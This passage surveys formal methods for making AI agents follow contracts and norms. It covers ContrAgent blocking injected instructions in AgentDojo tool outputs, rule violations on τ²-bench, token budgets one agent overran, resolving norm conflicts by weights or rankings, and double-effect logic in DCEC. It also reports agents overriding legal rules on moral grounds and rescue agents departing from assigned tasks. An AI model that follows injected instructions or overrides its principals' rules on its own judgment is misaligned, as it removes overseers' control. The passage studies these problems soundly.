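In AgentDojo, hostile instructions appear in emails and other tool outputs. Xiao and colleagues replayed recorded runs from 22 models and counted an attack as stopped if ContrAgent would have blocked a call. The attack success rate fell from 18.0% to 5.3%. However, the rules used each task's reference solution, which a deployed system would not have, to decide which recipients were legitimate. Rules learned from the attacks lowered the rate to 1.7%, but Xiao and colleagues tested them on the same attacks.

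The other two benchmarks used finished sessions. On R-Judge, which contains 301 unsafe records and 270 safe ones, ContrAgent flagged 87.0% of the unsafe records, and 97.0% of the records it flagged were unsafe. Xiao and colleagues wrote the rules from the benchmark's list of risks, so the result may not carry over to unlisted risks.

A study of 4,464 customer-service sessions on τ²-bench compared successful outcomes with compliance. Claude 3.7 completed 25% to 60% of tasks on all four attempts, depending on the domain, but it completed none of them four times without breaking a rule. This is mainly because nearly all of its successful sessions broke a rule against writing to the user and calling a tool in the same turn. If that rule is ignored, it completed 59%, 26% and 19% of tasks in the three domains on all four attempts without a violation.

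The models in these tests are now old, and newer ones may break fewer rules. ContrAgent's verdict on a given trace does not depend on which model produced it, so the coverage of the rules will remain a concern for longer. A language model helped write the rules, and people reviewed them. Xiao and colleagues leave the correctness of fully automatic translation to future work.

### Limits on resources

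Ye and Tan (2026), in *Agent Contracts*, focus on how much an agent may consume. They cite a system in which two agents asked each other for clarification for eleven days and ran up a bill of $47,000. Their contract has seven parts:

C = (I, O, S, R, T, Φ, Ψ)

I and O specify the inputs and outputs, S the skills that the agent may use, R its resource budgets, T its time limit, Φ the success criteria and Ψ the conditions that end the contract. Ye and Tan compare the budgets to prohibitions and the success criteria to obligations. Unlike a norm, a budget is enforced automatically by a monitor that halts an agent that exceeds it. This works for a program that is wasting money, but a courier that switched off at 19% would leave the patient without medicine.

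The boundary of the budget is ambiguous. The definition permits consumption up to and including the budget, but the rule for declaring a violation applies as soon as consumption equals it. An agent that uses exactly 100,000 tokens out of 100,000 has both kept the limit and broken it. (Tokens are the units of text that a language model processes.)

When one agent delegates work to others, together they must stay within the original budget. For example, an agent with 100,000 tokens could keep 10,000 in reserve and give three workers 30,000 each. Unused tokens return to a shared pool.

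The largest of the four experiments paired an agent that wrote code with one that reviewed it, on 70 programming problems. Under contract, the pair had a budget of 50,000 tokens, at most three rounds and regular updates on what remained. Without a contract, they had up to six rounds and no token limit. The contract reduced average token use from 34,606 to 3,461, while the share of problems solved fell from 60.0% to 52.9%. The drop in success was not statistically significant, but a real loss of that size could easily go undetected with only 70 problems. It is also unclear from this design whether the token savings came from the budget, the lower limit on rounds or the updates.

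Another experiment compared speed and effort settings on 50 logic puzzles. The fastest setting solved 70% of them, while the most generous solved 86% and used 75% more tokens. In 24 crisis-communication tasks, agents with a contract used 23% fewer tokens than agents without one, at similar quality. One agent without a contract never submitted an answer.

The remaining experiment gave 50 research topics to a team of three agents. Ye and Tan report no violations of the shared budget, meaning that the allocations never added up to more than the total. Actual consumption was harder to control, and one agent with a budget of 40,000 tokens used 56,000 before the monitor stopped it. This happened because the monitor receives the token count for a model call only when the call ends, so it can prevent the next call but cannot interrupt the current one. ContrAgent avoids this problem when it limits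 the number of refunds, because it can count each refund before it happens. For tokens, a designer can cap the length of each reply and refuse any call whose maximum token use exceeds the remaining budget.

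## When clauses conflict or cannot all be kept

Suppose a burst pipe closes corridor C for the whole day, and the charger in the pharmacy has stopped working. If the courier robot takes the detour at minute 0, it delivers on time but ends with 17% battery, which breaches clause 3. If it stays in the pharmacy, it keeps clause 3 but breaches clause 1. A robot that accepts only compliant plans would reject both options, even though it can't avoid doing one of them.

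### Conflicts and breaches

In a direct conflict, one clause requires an act and another forbids the same act under the same condition, as in the two fire-alarm clauses that produced a contradiction in DCEC. Clauses 1 and 3 do not conflict directly, since the robot can keep both on most days. They conflict today because the corridor is closed and the charger is broken. A breach that has already occurred is not a conflict. If the robot is still in the pharmacy at minute 31, it can no longer keep clause 1, but it can still keep clause 4 by notifying the nurse.

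A drafter can find and remove a direct conflict between clauses before the robot runs. When circumstances create the conflict, the robot has to choose which clause to breach. After a breach, it can only deal with the consequences.

Kasenberg and Scheutz (2017), in *Norm Conflict Resolution in Stochastic Domains*, define a conflict between φ and ψ as follows, where ◇ means "it is possible that":

Oφ ∧ Oψ ∧ ¬◇(φ ∧ ψ)

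The definition covers direct conflicts, where logic rules out φ ∧ ψ, and conflicts created by circumstances, where the facts rule it out. Some logics rule out both kinds of conflict because they accept two principles. The first is that obligations combine, so Oφ and Oψ give O(φ ∧ ψ). The second is that "ought" implies "can", so φ ∧ ψ must be possible, but the definition requires it to be impossible. A logic that represents conflicts must therefore reject at least one of these principles.

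### Finding conflicts in advance

*Classifying Norm Conflicts using Learned Semantic Representations* (2019) counts two norms as conflicting if they make the same act obligatory and prohibited, permitted and prohibited, or permitted and obligatory. In von Wright's logic every obligatory act is permitted, so the last pair is a conflict only if "permitted" also means that the agent may leave the act undone. *Contracts for Interacting Two-Party Systems* (2012) describes such a case, in which one party is obliged to do an act and also permitted not to do it. The other party must then leave the first party a way to meet its obligations without doing the act, which is impossible.

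*An automatic tool for checking multi-party contracts* (2018) also looks for obligations to perform two different acts that the designer has listed as incompatible. The designer can declare two acts incompatible no matter who performs them, or only when the same individual performs both, as with ordering a drug and approving the order. Such a checker would miss the courier's conflict unless the designer had listed "take the detour" and "keep the battery at 20%" as incompatible when the charger is broken.

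Some conflicts depend on timing. *Sound Conflict Analysis for Timed Contract Automata* (Azzopardi and Pace, 2024) gives an example in which whoever holds a resource must release it within 15 minutes of a request, and nobody may release a resource halfway through a high-priority transaction. These clauses conflict only if a request arrives during such a transaction. Another clause removes the conflict by forbidding anyone to start a high-priority transaction while a request is pending.

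Azzopardi and Pace count it as a conflict whenever opposing norms are in force at the same time. If a party must perform an action between time 0 and time 10 but is forbidden to perform it between 0 and 5, they report a conflict, even though the party can comply by acting at time 7. They acknowledge that a more lenient definition would also be useful. Their strict definition suits a drafter, who would want to know about the overlap. A robot would be wrong to breach either norm because of the overlap, since it can comply with both by waiting until the prohibition ends and then acting.

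### Possible responses

Here is what the courier would do under five responses to its conflict:

| Response | What the courier does | What the response assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed ranking | Takes the detour if delivery ranks above the battery | One order of importance suits every case |
| Exception | Takes the detour if clause 3 has an exception for a broken charger | The drafter foresaw the problem |
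| Least total weight | Takes the detour if the battery clause has the lower weight | Breaches are comparable and their weights can be added |
| Reparation | Stays, then notifies the nurse | The further duty is an acceptable substitute |
| Refusal or renegotiation | Reports the problem and asks for a change | Somebody with authority replies in time |

A robot that prefers breaches that have a reparation stays in the pharmacy, because clause 4 provides one for a late delivery and no clause provides one for a low battery. This is probably the worst result for the patient. A drafter who adds a contrary-to-duty clause is not necessarily saying that the breach it covers is preferable.

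Asking first is better than it looks in the table. The courier can leave on the detour at minute 5 and still arrive at minute 30, so it can report the fault at minute 0, wait five minutes for a reply, and be no worse off if none comes. If somebody repairs the charger by minute 3, the robot charges for two minutes, leaves with 46%, arrives with 21%, and keeps the whole contract.

An exception differs from the other responses because it removes the breach. *Autonomous Agents and Policy Compliance* (Tummala and Inclezan, 2025) combines defeasible rules with strict ones, which have no exceptions. An agent can still break a strict rule, but it incurs a penalty.

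Weights can imitate exceptions. Engesser and Ciabattoni suggest giving the more specific norm a higher weight, so that the agent follows it whenever it applies. The agent then behaves correctly, but the general norm stays in force and counts as breached. Suppose a rule against deliveries during an evacuation outweighs clause 1. A robot that stays away from the burning ward still breaches clause 1, and clause 4 then requires it to send a lateness notice to a nurse who is busy evacuating patients. If the rule were a real exception to clause 1, there would be no breach and the robot would not have to send the notice.

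### Rankings and weights

When only two clauses conflict, a ranking and a set of weights give the same answer. Any weights that put delivery above the battery send the courier on the detour. The two methods can differ when avoiding one major breach means committing several minor ones. Suppose delivery has weight 5 and the battery clause weight 2, and the hospital adds two more clauses of weight 2, which ban the courier from the kitchen and the loading bay. If the detour crosses both, it breaches three clauses with a total weight of 6, which is more than the 5 for failing to deliver, so the courier stays put. Under a ranking with delivery at the top, it would take the detour however many lesser clauses it breached.

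Kasenberg and Scheutz combine the two ideas. They let a designer rank norms and then use weights to compare norms of equal rank. Their example is a vacuum-cleaning robot with four norms:

| Norm | Weight |
|---|---|
| Keep all rooms clean | 1 |
| Do not talk to people while they are speaking | 5 |
| Do not get damaged | 200 |
| Do not injure people or let them come to harm | 40,000 |

The robot can warn a person about a dangerous mess. With these weights, it should interrupt a conversation to do so.

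Planners often look for the policy with the best chance of satisfying every norm. If the norms conflict, that chance is zero for every policy, so it can't be used to distinguish a good policy from a terrible one. Kasenberg and Scheutz therefore let the robot suspend a norm for one time step, with a penalty proportional to the norm's weight. The robot can then minimise the total penalty, which in effect means ignoring the least important norms for the shortest time.

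If a violation is penalized at every step, its duration matters, and this can reverse the courier's decision. On the detour, the battery reads below 20% at minutes 23, 24 and 25. At 2 points a minute, the penalty reaches 6 by the time the robot arrives, while a missed delivery is penalized once, at 5 points. A long violation can also outweigh a more serious one when the gap between their weights is large. Without discounting, 201 steps of damage to the vacuum cleaner add up to a penalty of 40,200, which is more than the penalty for one step of injury to a person. Their model includes a discount factor that makes later steps count for less, so whether this happens depends on how steep the discount is.

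A true ranking avoids the problem. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* mentions both weighting and ranking norms for agents that learn from rewards. To rank norms, a designer keeps a separate estimate for each one and compares actions on the most important norm first, using the next norm only to break ties. This method is called lexicographic because dictionaries order words the same way.

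### The carbon monoxide scenario

In the carbon monoxide scenario of Bringsjord and colleagues, one of the conflicting duties comes from outside the contract. A family is asleep during a blizzard at night, in a house that an artificial agent oversees. The parents' phones are set to "Do Not Disturb" and there is no landline. When a basement sensor shows carbon monoxide rising, the agent notifies the nearest firehouse. It finds that the central alarm's battery is dead, and then the readings rise in the bedrooms too. The agent concludes that someone may well suffer brain damage or die before the firefighters arrive.

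The agent could wake the family in many ways, but each would violate at least one legal prohibition created by the contracts in force. Bringsjord and colleagues therefore use a dialect of DCEC with two obligation operators, Oₗ for legal obligations and Oₘ for moral ones. They write that the moral obligation to save the family overrides the legal prohibitions. The agent turns on the television in the parents' bedroom at full volume and flashes a warning to leave.

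That conclusion is surely right, but the paper states it without deriving it. It gives no formula for the moral duty or the prohibitions, and no rule that relates Oₘ to Oₗ. The two operators only record where each duty comes from. If rule R₁₄ applied to both, the agent would intend to make a noise and intend not to, and the earlier contradiction would return. A derivation needs at least a rule that stops the legal duty from becoming an intention when a moral duty opposes it.

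A rule that Oₘ always overrides Oₗ is too strong, because a moral duty to be friendly would then justify breaking a legal duty of confidentiality. The rule would also make the agent's safety depend on whoever writes the Oₘ formulae, since a carelessly written one could override every contract in the house. It also doesn't help the agent choose between the television and a phone call that breaks through "Do Not Disturb", which requires some measure of how serious each violation is.

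The ban on loud noise at night could easily have included an exception for danger to life, which might have avoided the conflict by giving the agent a permitted way to wake the family. Separate operators are most useful for cases that nobody foresaw, but those are also the cases where it is hardest to know in advance which duty should take priority.

### Choosing the least serious breach

Engesser and Ciabattoni turn the choice into an optimisation problem. The designer supplies:

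- the facts that the agent's decision cannot change, including what the agent believes
- the atoms that the agent sets directly, such as "move right"
- a constraint stating which combinations of these atoms are possible
- the relevant norms, each with a positive whole number as its weight.

The cost of a decision is the total weight of the norms it breaches. If the agent's beliefs leave several situations open, the agent assumes the worst of them:

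cost(d) = the largest value, over all situations s that the agent considers possible under decision d, of the total weight of the norms breached in s

The agent picks a decision with the lowest cost. Engesser and Ciabattoni also define a cost based on the actual situation instead of the agent's beliefs.

Suppose a self-driving car ought to move right to let an emergency vehicle pass (weight 1) but must not do so if there is a cyclist on that side (weight 2). The car doesn't know whether there is one. Moving right could violate the clause with weight 2, while staying violates the one with weight 1, so the car should stay given what it believes. But staying is actually right only if there is a cyclist. If there isn't, the car could have moved right without violating either clause, and it has needlessly blocked the emergency vehicle.

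Engesser and Ciabattoni defend the worst-case assumption by arguing that the best case would be unrealistic and that an average would wrongly treat all possible situations as equally likely. But an agent often has some idea of the odds. Suppose the courier doesn't know whether corridor C is open, and a closed corridor would make it breach the delivery clause, which has weight 5. The worst case is a breach of weight 5 if it tries the corridor and weight 2 if it takes the detour, so it takes the detour and breaches clause 3, even if corridors close only once a year. To minimize the expected weight of its breaches, it should try the corridor whenever the chance of a closure is below 2/5.

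### The courier with a false belief

The courier problem needs some rewriting before it fits this framework, which has no model of what actions cause. An atom is either fixed in advance or chosen by the agent, so "the medicine arrives by minute 30" cannot simply follow from taking a route. The designer has to work out the consequences and state the clauses as duties about the choice itself. Let x mean that the robot takes the detour at minute 0, l that it leaves the pharmacy at minute 0, k that the corridor is closed, and m that the charger is broken:

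| Clause | Formula | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| 1, if the corridor is closed | **O**(x \| k) | 5 |
| 1, if the corridor is open | **O**(l \| ¬k) | 5 |
| 3 | **F**(x \| m) | 2 |

The constraint x → l says that taking the detour involves leaving. Now suppose the robot knows about the charger but wrongly believes that the corridor is open:

| Decision | Cost by the robot's beliefs | Cost by the facts |
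|---|---|---|
| Detour | 2 | 2 |
| Corridor | 0 | 5 |
| Stay | 5 | 5 |

The robot sets off for the corridor, expecting to keep its whole contract. It would have done better with the detour.

At minute 4 the robot reaches the closed door with 38% of its charge and has to decide again. If it goes back and takes the detour, it arrives at minute 33 with 9% charge, having breached both clauses, whose weights add up to 7. If it stops at the door, it breaches only clause 1, which has a weight of 5. A robot that minimises the total weight of breached clauses therefore stops there with the medicine on board, since no clause requires it to deliver the medicine after the deadline.

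### When belief and fact agree

Engesser and Ciabattoni prove that the two costs are equal for every decision if the problem is local and truthful and every decision open to the agent is consistent with the facts. A problem is local if each norm's condition refers only to the agent's own beliefs, and the agent either controls or has a definite belief about the norm's existence and what it requires. A problem is truthful if the agent's beliefs about the fixed facts are correct.

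They make the car example local by rewriting its norms. The car ought to move right if it believes an emergency vehicle is coming and has ruled out a cyclist. It must not move right if it cannot rule out a cyclist. A car that is unsure about the cyclist now breaches no norm by staying where it is, whether or not a cyclist is there. The two conditions can't both hold, so the norms never conflict and their relative weights don't matter.

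Suppose the courier's clause 1 is rewritten in the same way, so that it requires the detour if the robot believes the corridor is closed, and otherwise requires it to leave by either route. A robot that wrongly believes the corridor is open then complies by heading for the corridor. The cost is zero both by its beliefs and by the facts, because the clause is now about what the robot believes. The two assessments agree even though the problem isn't truthful, and the medicine still doesn't arrive.

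Norms about beliefs are reasonable for judging whether the robot did its best with the information it had. A hospital also needs to know whether the medicine arrived, so it should keep the original clause, even though the robot will sometimes breach it without knowing.

### The reduction to MaxSAT

Local problems have a practical advantage because, as Engesser and Ciabattoni show, they translate efficiently into weighted partial MaxSAT, a standard problem for which good software exists. A solver receives hard constraints and weighted soft constraints, and looks for true-or-false values that satisfy all the hard constraints and minimise the total weight of the soft ones that fail.

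The translation works as follows:

1. Make the limits on the agent's decisions hard constraints.
2. For each norm n, write a formula stating when the agent breaches it. Replace everything except the agent's decisions with "true" or "false", according to its beliefs.
3. Add a new variable zₙ and a hard constraint that makes zₙ true exactly when that formula is true.
4. Add the soft constraint ¬zₙ, with the weight of the norm.

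In the local version of the courier's clauses, if the robot correctly believes that the corridor is closed and the charger broken, it breaches clause 1 by not taking the detour and clause 3 by taking it. The hard constraints are x → l, z₁ ↔ ¬x and z₃ ↔ x, and the soft ones are ¬z₁ with weight 5 and ¬z₃ with weight 2. The solver returns the detour because setting x to true violates only ¬z₃, which has a lower weight than ¬z₁, the soft constraint violated when x is false.

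A person can do this in their head, but 30 yes-or-no decisions have over a billion combinations. Engesser and Ciabattoni leave the implementation and experiments to future work, so it is unknown how well the method handles such problems. The solver finds the best decision given the agent's beliefs, so better software would not have warned the courier about the closed corridor.

### Agents that depart from their task

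An assigned task can conflict with something else worth doing. *Moral Rebel Agents* (Muñoz-Avila, Aha and Rizzo, 2026) compared five simulated rescue agents on 1,000 random maps. Each map was a 20-by-20 grid with five victims and five hazard zones, and the user assigned one victim to the agent. The agent had to pick up a victim within 45 time units and take them to a safe place. It could carry two people at once. Entering a hazard zone always counted as breaking a norm.

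The agents differed in three features. Some would divert to rescue other victims nearby, some avoided hazard zones, and one diverted only if it could still reach the assigned victim in time. The last column gives results from a version in which hazard zones did not slow the agents down:

| Agent | Diverts to other victims | Avoids hazard zones | Protects its assigned task | Assigned victim rescued |
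|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amoral | No | No | – | 100% |
| Utilitarian | Yes | No | No | 63.3% |
| Deontic | No | Yes | – | 81.1% |
| Utilitarian-deontic | Yes | Yes | No | 50.7% |
| Dutiful | Yes | Yes | Yes | 81.1% |

The dutiful agent rescued an average of 1.54 people per map, compared with 1.36 for the utilitarian-deontic agent. Neither agent ever entered a hazard zone. Protecting the assigned task therefore did not reduce the total number of rescues. The comparison is imperfect because the dutiful agent could make only one extra rescue per mission, while the other agent had no such limit.

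In another version, each hazard cell took six time units to enter instead of one. The amoral agent's success rate then fell to 72.6%, below the deontic agent's 81.3%, because its short cuts had become slow. Without the delays, following the norm lowered the success rate. The deontic agent failed to rescue the assigned victim on about 19% of maps, while an agent that ignored the norm always succeeded. Some of these failures may be due to the deontic agent's simple method, which replaces one step at a time and never plans a new route. Anyone who saw only the version with delays might conclude that following the norm helps with the task.

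The utilitarian agent is also less utilitarian than its name suggests. It diverts if its utility score will be higher once it has picked up the new victim. The score gives 50 points for a person on board and subtracts 100 for each death, but the agent calculates it only up to the pickup, so it can miss a death that its diversion causes later. A utilitarian agent that calculated the score for the whole mission might behave much more like the dutiful one.

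The dutiful agent's test is the part that is useful for contracts. A courier could apply it when a nurse asks for an extra errand, and accept only if it can still deliver the medicine on time. The test would not help with the carbon monoxide scenario. The three agents that avoid hazards treat the norm as overriding, so an agent built like them would presumably have obeyed a ban on noise and left the family asleep.

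### Do weights turn duties into prices?

A common worry about weights is that they let an agent treat a breach as acceptable as long as it takes the penalty. If missing a delivery carries a penalty of 5 and some other activity is worth 6, the agent will skip the delivery and consider the matter settled. People treat some penalties this way, for instance when they park illegally and accept the fine. But a hospital that forbids a robot to enter an operating theatre does not mean that the robot may enter if it accepts a penalty.

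The objection applies fully to agents that add breaches and benefits on one scale. One reply is to set the penalty higher than anything a breach could gain. In *NormGym* (2026), a set of simulated environments for testing whether agents pick up norms, each of two goals earns 10 points, a breach loses 20, and each step loses 0.1, for up to 100 steps. Breaking a norm to save time can save at most 10 points, which is less than the penalty, so it never scores better than a compliant route to the same goals.

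That guarantee holds only when a compliant route exists. If there is none, an agent that breaches a norm once and reaches both goals in 40 steps scores 20 − 20 − 4 = −4, while one that spends all 100 steps without reaching a goal scores −10. Breaching the norm therefore gives the higher score. A higher penalty would prevent this, but the designer has to work out how high it must be for every situation the agent might meet.

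Tummala and Inclezan rank penalties and time by priority instead of putting them on a common scale. In normal mode, their self-driving agent minimises penalty points first and time second, so it never accepts extra penalty points to save time. Emergency mode reverses the order. On one trip, the normal agent takes 67 time units with no penalties, while the emergency agent takes 30 and collects 15 points, partly for driving at 85 mph where the limit is 25.

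The objection applies even more strongly to the emergency mode, since the agent will accept any number of points to save one unit of time. The penalty scale also does little to restrain it, because exceeding the limit by 60 mph incurs the same 3 points as exceeding it by 20. Tummala and Inclezan respond by assigning a special high penalty to violations of rules that protect pedestrians and schoolchildren, and rejecting any plan that incurs it. In one test, their emergency agent stops for people crossing the road, while an earlier system that looked only for the shortest plan drives on.

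A hard constraint of this kind can leave the agent with no plan when every option harms somebody. For such cases, Tummala and Inclezan suggest replacing it with an instruction to minimise harm to people before considering anything else. The agent then uses weights again, but only to compare one harm with another.

The objection applies less to Engesser and Ciabattoni's framework because its total counts only breaches. Every weight is positive, so a decision that keeps all the norms has a total of zero and beats every decision that doesn't. An agent cannot justify breaching a norm by saving time or achieving goals, only by avoiding other breaches. This protection disappears if a designer adds a norm such as "finish quickly", because convenience then has a weight too.

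Someone who pays a price owes nothing more, but an agent that has breached a clause may still owe a notice, an apology or a late delivery. Weights do not represent these duties, so the contract has to state them. If the courier takes the detour and arrives with 17% battery, it has made the right choice but still breached clause 3. The hospital may well want a clause requiring the robot to report the low battery, so that somebody can bring a charger to the ward before it is stranded there.

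## Norm formulae in machine ethics

Suppose the courier robot has to pass through a patient's room on its way to the ward. On one trip, the noise of its wheels wakes the patient. On another, the far door is shut, so the robot wakes the patient to get him to open it. The robot keeps all four clauses of the contract on both trips, but many people would object more to the second, because the robot used the patient to get through the door.

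Checking both trips against the contract gives the same result. Machine ethics adds questions about what an agent intends, why it acts, and whether a harm is a side effect of its plan or a means to its goal. Researchers have tried to answer these questions with the same kinds of formulae that express contracts.

### The doctrine of double effect

The doctrine of double effect sometimes permits a harm that is a foreseen side effect of doing good, even where it would not permit the same harm as a means to that good (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Doctrine of Double Effect*). Govindarajulu and Bringsjord formalise the doctrine in *On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect*, partly because experiments had found that people's judgements about moral dilemmas tend to fit it.

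They use DCEC and divide the doctrine into these conditions:

| Condition | In words | Formal test |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The action is not forbidden | See below |
| 2 | The good outweighs the harm by more than a threshold γ | Γ proves that the net utility exceeds γ |
| 3a | The agent intends the good effects | Γ proves that the agent intends at least one good effect |
| 3b | The agent does not intend any bad effect | Γ does not prove that the agent intends one |
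| 4 | No bad effect is a means to a good one | Γ proves that no bad effect is such a means |
| 5 | The agent would rather be in a different situation and not have to act | None in this paper |

Utility is a number that the designer assigns to each state of the world at each time, up to a chosen horizon. A longer horizon doesn't always give a stronger version of the doctrine, although Govindarajulu and Bringsjord write that it does. For example, an operation that causes a day of pain and then years of health fails condition 2 with a one-day horizon but passes with a longer one.

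The doctrine can rule out some plans that a contract allows, but Condition 1 prevents it from excusing a breach. In the carbon monoxide scenario, the contracts forbid every way of waking the family, so the doctrine does not permit playing the television loudly, however many lives that would save.

### A misplaced negation

In DCEC, a ban on action α in situation σ is a duty not to perform it:

O(a, t, σ, ¬happens(action(a, α), t))

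"The action is not forbidden" should therefore mean that Γ does not prove this formula. The printed condition contains an extra negation:

Γ ⊬ ¬O(a, t, σ, ¬happens(action(a, α), t))

This condition works backwards, because an action passes when Γ does not prove that it is free of a ban. Suppose Γ contains a ban on entering corridor C at minute 12. If Γ is consistent, it does not also prove the negation of that ban, so entering the corridor passes. If the hospital replaces the ban with a formula stating that the robot is not forbidden to enter, entering fails.

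There are two natural repairs:

- Γ ⊬ O(a, t, σ, ¬happens(action(a, α), t)). Nobody can prove that the action is forbidden.
- Γ ⊢ ¬O(a, t, σ, ¬happens(action(a, α), t)). Somebody can prove that the action is not forbidden.

The two repairs differ in the same way as the two contract tests for plans. If Γ contains nothing about fire alarms, a robot may set one off under the weaker repair but not under the stronger one.

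There is a similar slip later in the same paper. Its list of the information needed to check an agent gives ¬O(a, t, σ, ¬φ) as the form of a prohibition, but this formula means that φ is not forbidden. *Counterfactual Conditionals in Quantified Modal Logic* (Govindarajulu and Bringsjord, 2017) uses the same pattern correctly, to describe a situation in which the agent has an action that is not forbidden.

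The slip probably did not affect the published simulations. If their background contains neither a ban on the tested actions nor an explicit permission for them, the printed condition and the weaker repair both allow those actions.

### Telling a means from a side effect

Condition 4 needs a test for whether one effect is a means to another. The event calculus has none, so Govindarajulu and Bringsjord add one. They remove from Γ every formula that mentions the things involved in a harm. If some later good then no longer comes about, the harm counts as a means to it.

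In the courier's case, waking the patient involves the patient himself. If he were absent, the robot that only made a noise would still reach the ward, so waking him was a side effect. The robot that needed him to open the door would not get through, so waking him was a means.

The formula for this test also seems to contain a mistake. As printed, it keeps only the formulae that mention the patient, which is the reverse of what the explanation describes.

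Even when corrected, the test removes the whole person rather than only the harm, so it can give the wrong answer. Suppose a porter strains his back while carrying medicine upstairs. Without the porter, the medicine would not arrive, so the test classifies his strained back as a means to the delivery. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord call the definition far from perfect and offer it as a first attempt.

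### The trolley simulations

They tested the conditions on two well-known dilemmas. A runaway trolley is heading towards two people, P₁ and P₂, who cannot get out of the way. In the first, the agent can switch the trolley to a side track, where it will kill a third person, P₃. In the second, the agent can push P₃ in front of the trolley, which stops it but kills him.

The trolley moves one position per time step. P₁ stands at position 4 and P₂ at position 5. The switch sends the trolley from position 3 to the start of the side track, and P₃ stands at position 3 of that track. In the other scenario, the agent pushes P₃ onto position 3 of the main track. Each death has a utility of −1 per time step, everything else has a utility of 0, and the threshold γ is 0.5.

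For illustration, take a horizon of time 10 and count each person as dead from the moment the trolley arrives:

| Action | Deaths | Total utility | Gain over doing nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | P₁ at time 4, P₂ at time 5 | −13 | – |
| Switch | P₃ at time 6 | −5 | 8 |
| Push | P₃ at time 3 | −8 | 5 |

Switching and pushing both easily exceed the threshold. But this calculation compares what happens with and without the action, while the printed formula adds up the states the action starts and subtracts those it ends. Switching starts P₃'s death, but it does not end the deaths of P₁ and P₂, because they never die. Taken literally, the formula gives switching a total of −5, so switching fails. Condition 3a has the same problem, since no state in the simulation has a positive utility and the action ends no bad one. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord simulated each scenario with and without the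 action, so they presumably meant to count a prevented death as a benefit.

The reported times, in seconds, were:

| Scenario | Formulae in Γ | Simulation without the action | Simulation with the action | Check of condition 4 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switch | 39 | 0.591 | 1.116 | 0.49 | Permitted |
| Push | 38 | 0.602 | 0.801 | 0.055 | Not permitted |

Checking conditions 1, 3a and 3b with ShadowProver took another 0.57 seconds for both scenarios combined. All three hold in both scenarios, which differ only on condition 4. In one, P₁ and P₂ would still survive if the agent switched the trolley and P₃ were not there, while in the other they survive only because P₃'s body stops the trolley.

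Condition 3b does not rule out the push because DCEC has no rule that makes an agent intend the means to its ends. The agent intends to save two people, and nothing in Γ implies that it intends P₃'s death. The philosopher Frances Kamm's doctrine of triple effect can allow a harm as a means as long as the agent does not intend it. A formalization of her doctrine that dropped condition 4 and kept the others would permit the agent to push P₃.

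### What the designer supplied

The designer gives the agent the duty to save P₁ and P₂ as a formula in Γ, and rule R₁₄ turns that duty into an intention. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord would like the agent to derive the duty from more basic premises, but they point out that people in the experiments also received an explicit instruction to save the pair. The simulations therefore show that the usual verdicts can be derived in the logic once the duty, the utilities and the facts are supplied, but not that an agent could recognise such a duty in an unfamiliar situation.

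The simulations also leave out uncertainty. If the switch works nine times out of ten, Γ does not prove that the trolley will change tracks, so it cannot prove that the benefit exceeds the threshold. An agent using this version of the doctrine would then do nothing, however many people were on the main track.

In the trolley simulations, everything in Γ is true, but real agents often depend on what others tell them. *Automated argument adjudication to solve ethical problems in multi-agent environments* (Bringsjord, Govindarajulu and Giancola, 2021) considers an agent that has to solve an ethical problem using reports from other artificial agents, which may themselves be passing on reports.

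### The omitted condition

The 2017 simulations skip condition 5, which requires the agent to wish that it did not have to act. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord later formalised this condition as two requirements. The agent must desire to be in a situation where it has a permitted action with no bad effects, and it must believe that it would not perform the harmful action there.

The second part is a counterfactual conditional, a statement about what would happen if things were different. The ordinary arrow would make any such statement true, because its condition is false. Let φ ↪ ψ mean "if φ were true, ψ would be true". A reasoner can prove φ ↪ ψ from Γ if φ contradicts itself, or if some subset Γ′ of Γ meets two conditions:

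- Γ′ is consistent with φ.
- Γ′ and φ together prove ψ.

Under this definition, the reasoner drops whatever conflicts with φ and derives what follows. But it can choose what to drop. Suppose Γ contains "the battery is flat" and "if the battery is flat, the robot stays in the pharmacy", and let φ be "the robot leaves the pharmacy". If the reasoner keeps only the first formula, it proves that the battery would be flat if the robot left, and if it keeps only the second, it proves that the battery would not be flat. In the same way, an agent could believe both that it would push someone in a different situation and that it would not. We therefore learn little about the agent from a proof of condition 5 unless there is also a rule for choosing which formulae to keep.

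The search also takes a lot of computation, since 15 premises give 32,768 subsets to consider in the worst case. In the trolley dilemmas, the desire took about 0.78 seconds to prove and the counterfactual belief about 8.4 seconds. On 16 small test problems, true counterfactuals took an average of 2.5 seconds, compared with 0.17 seconds for an ordinary conditional with the same antecedent.

### Checking agents built in other ways

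*On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect* also suggests using the doctrine to check agents that do not run on DCEC. This check needs more information than an agent's utilities and actions. For example, two self-driving cars might each have to hit either a dog or a person, and both hit the dog. If one of them has learned to like killing dogs and intends to do so whenever it can, its action fails condition 3b because it intends the harm.

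The checker needs access to the agent's intentions and prohibitions. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord conclude that an agent that is a complete black box cannot be verified. Such an agent could report its intentions in words, but the check would then depend on those reports being honest.

A planner is easier to check because its goal is explicit. One suggested definition for planners counts an effect as a means to a later one if some action in the plan requires the first effect and a later action produces the second. In the courier example, the patient has to be awake to open the door, and the robot delivers the medicine afterwards, so waking him counts as a means to the delivery. But the definition misses the most direct cases, in which the same action requires the first effect and produces the second, so waking the patient does not count as a means to opening the door.

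Lindner, Bentzen and Nebel (2017) built HERA, a software library that applies several ethical principles to the same causal model of a situation, so a designer can see where the principles give different results. The principles include double effect and utilitarianism, under which only total benefit matters. The researchers' robot, IMMANUEL, uses the library and explains its decisions to people.

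### Weakness of will and virtue

DCEC's developers have also used it to model akrasia, or weakness of will. Suppose the courier knows that it must leave by minute 18 but stays on its charger because it wants a full battery. A robot delayed by a faulty clock or a locked door would also breach clause 1, but not through akrasia. A "selfish" BOID agent is different again, because it ranks desires above obligations as a matter of policy. A hospital would want to know the cause of a breach, since a new clock will not correct akrasia.

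Another line of work concerns character. Govindarajulu, Bringsjord and Ghosh (2018), in *Toward the Engineering of Virtuous Machines*, formalise a theory by the philosopher Linda Zagzebski in which people learn virtues from those they admire. Learning proceeds in three steps:

1. The agent admires another agent's action if it is pleased by the action and believes that its total utility is positive.
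2. After enough such actions, it treats the other agent as an exemplar.
3. It looks for what the exemplar does in similar situations, generalises, and adopts the pattern as its own trait.

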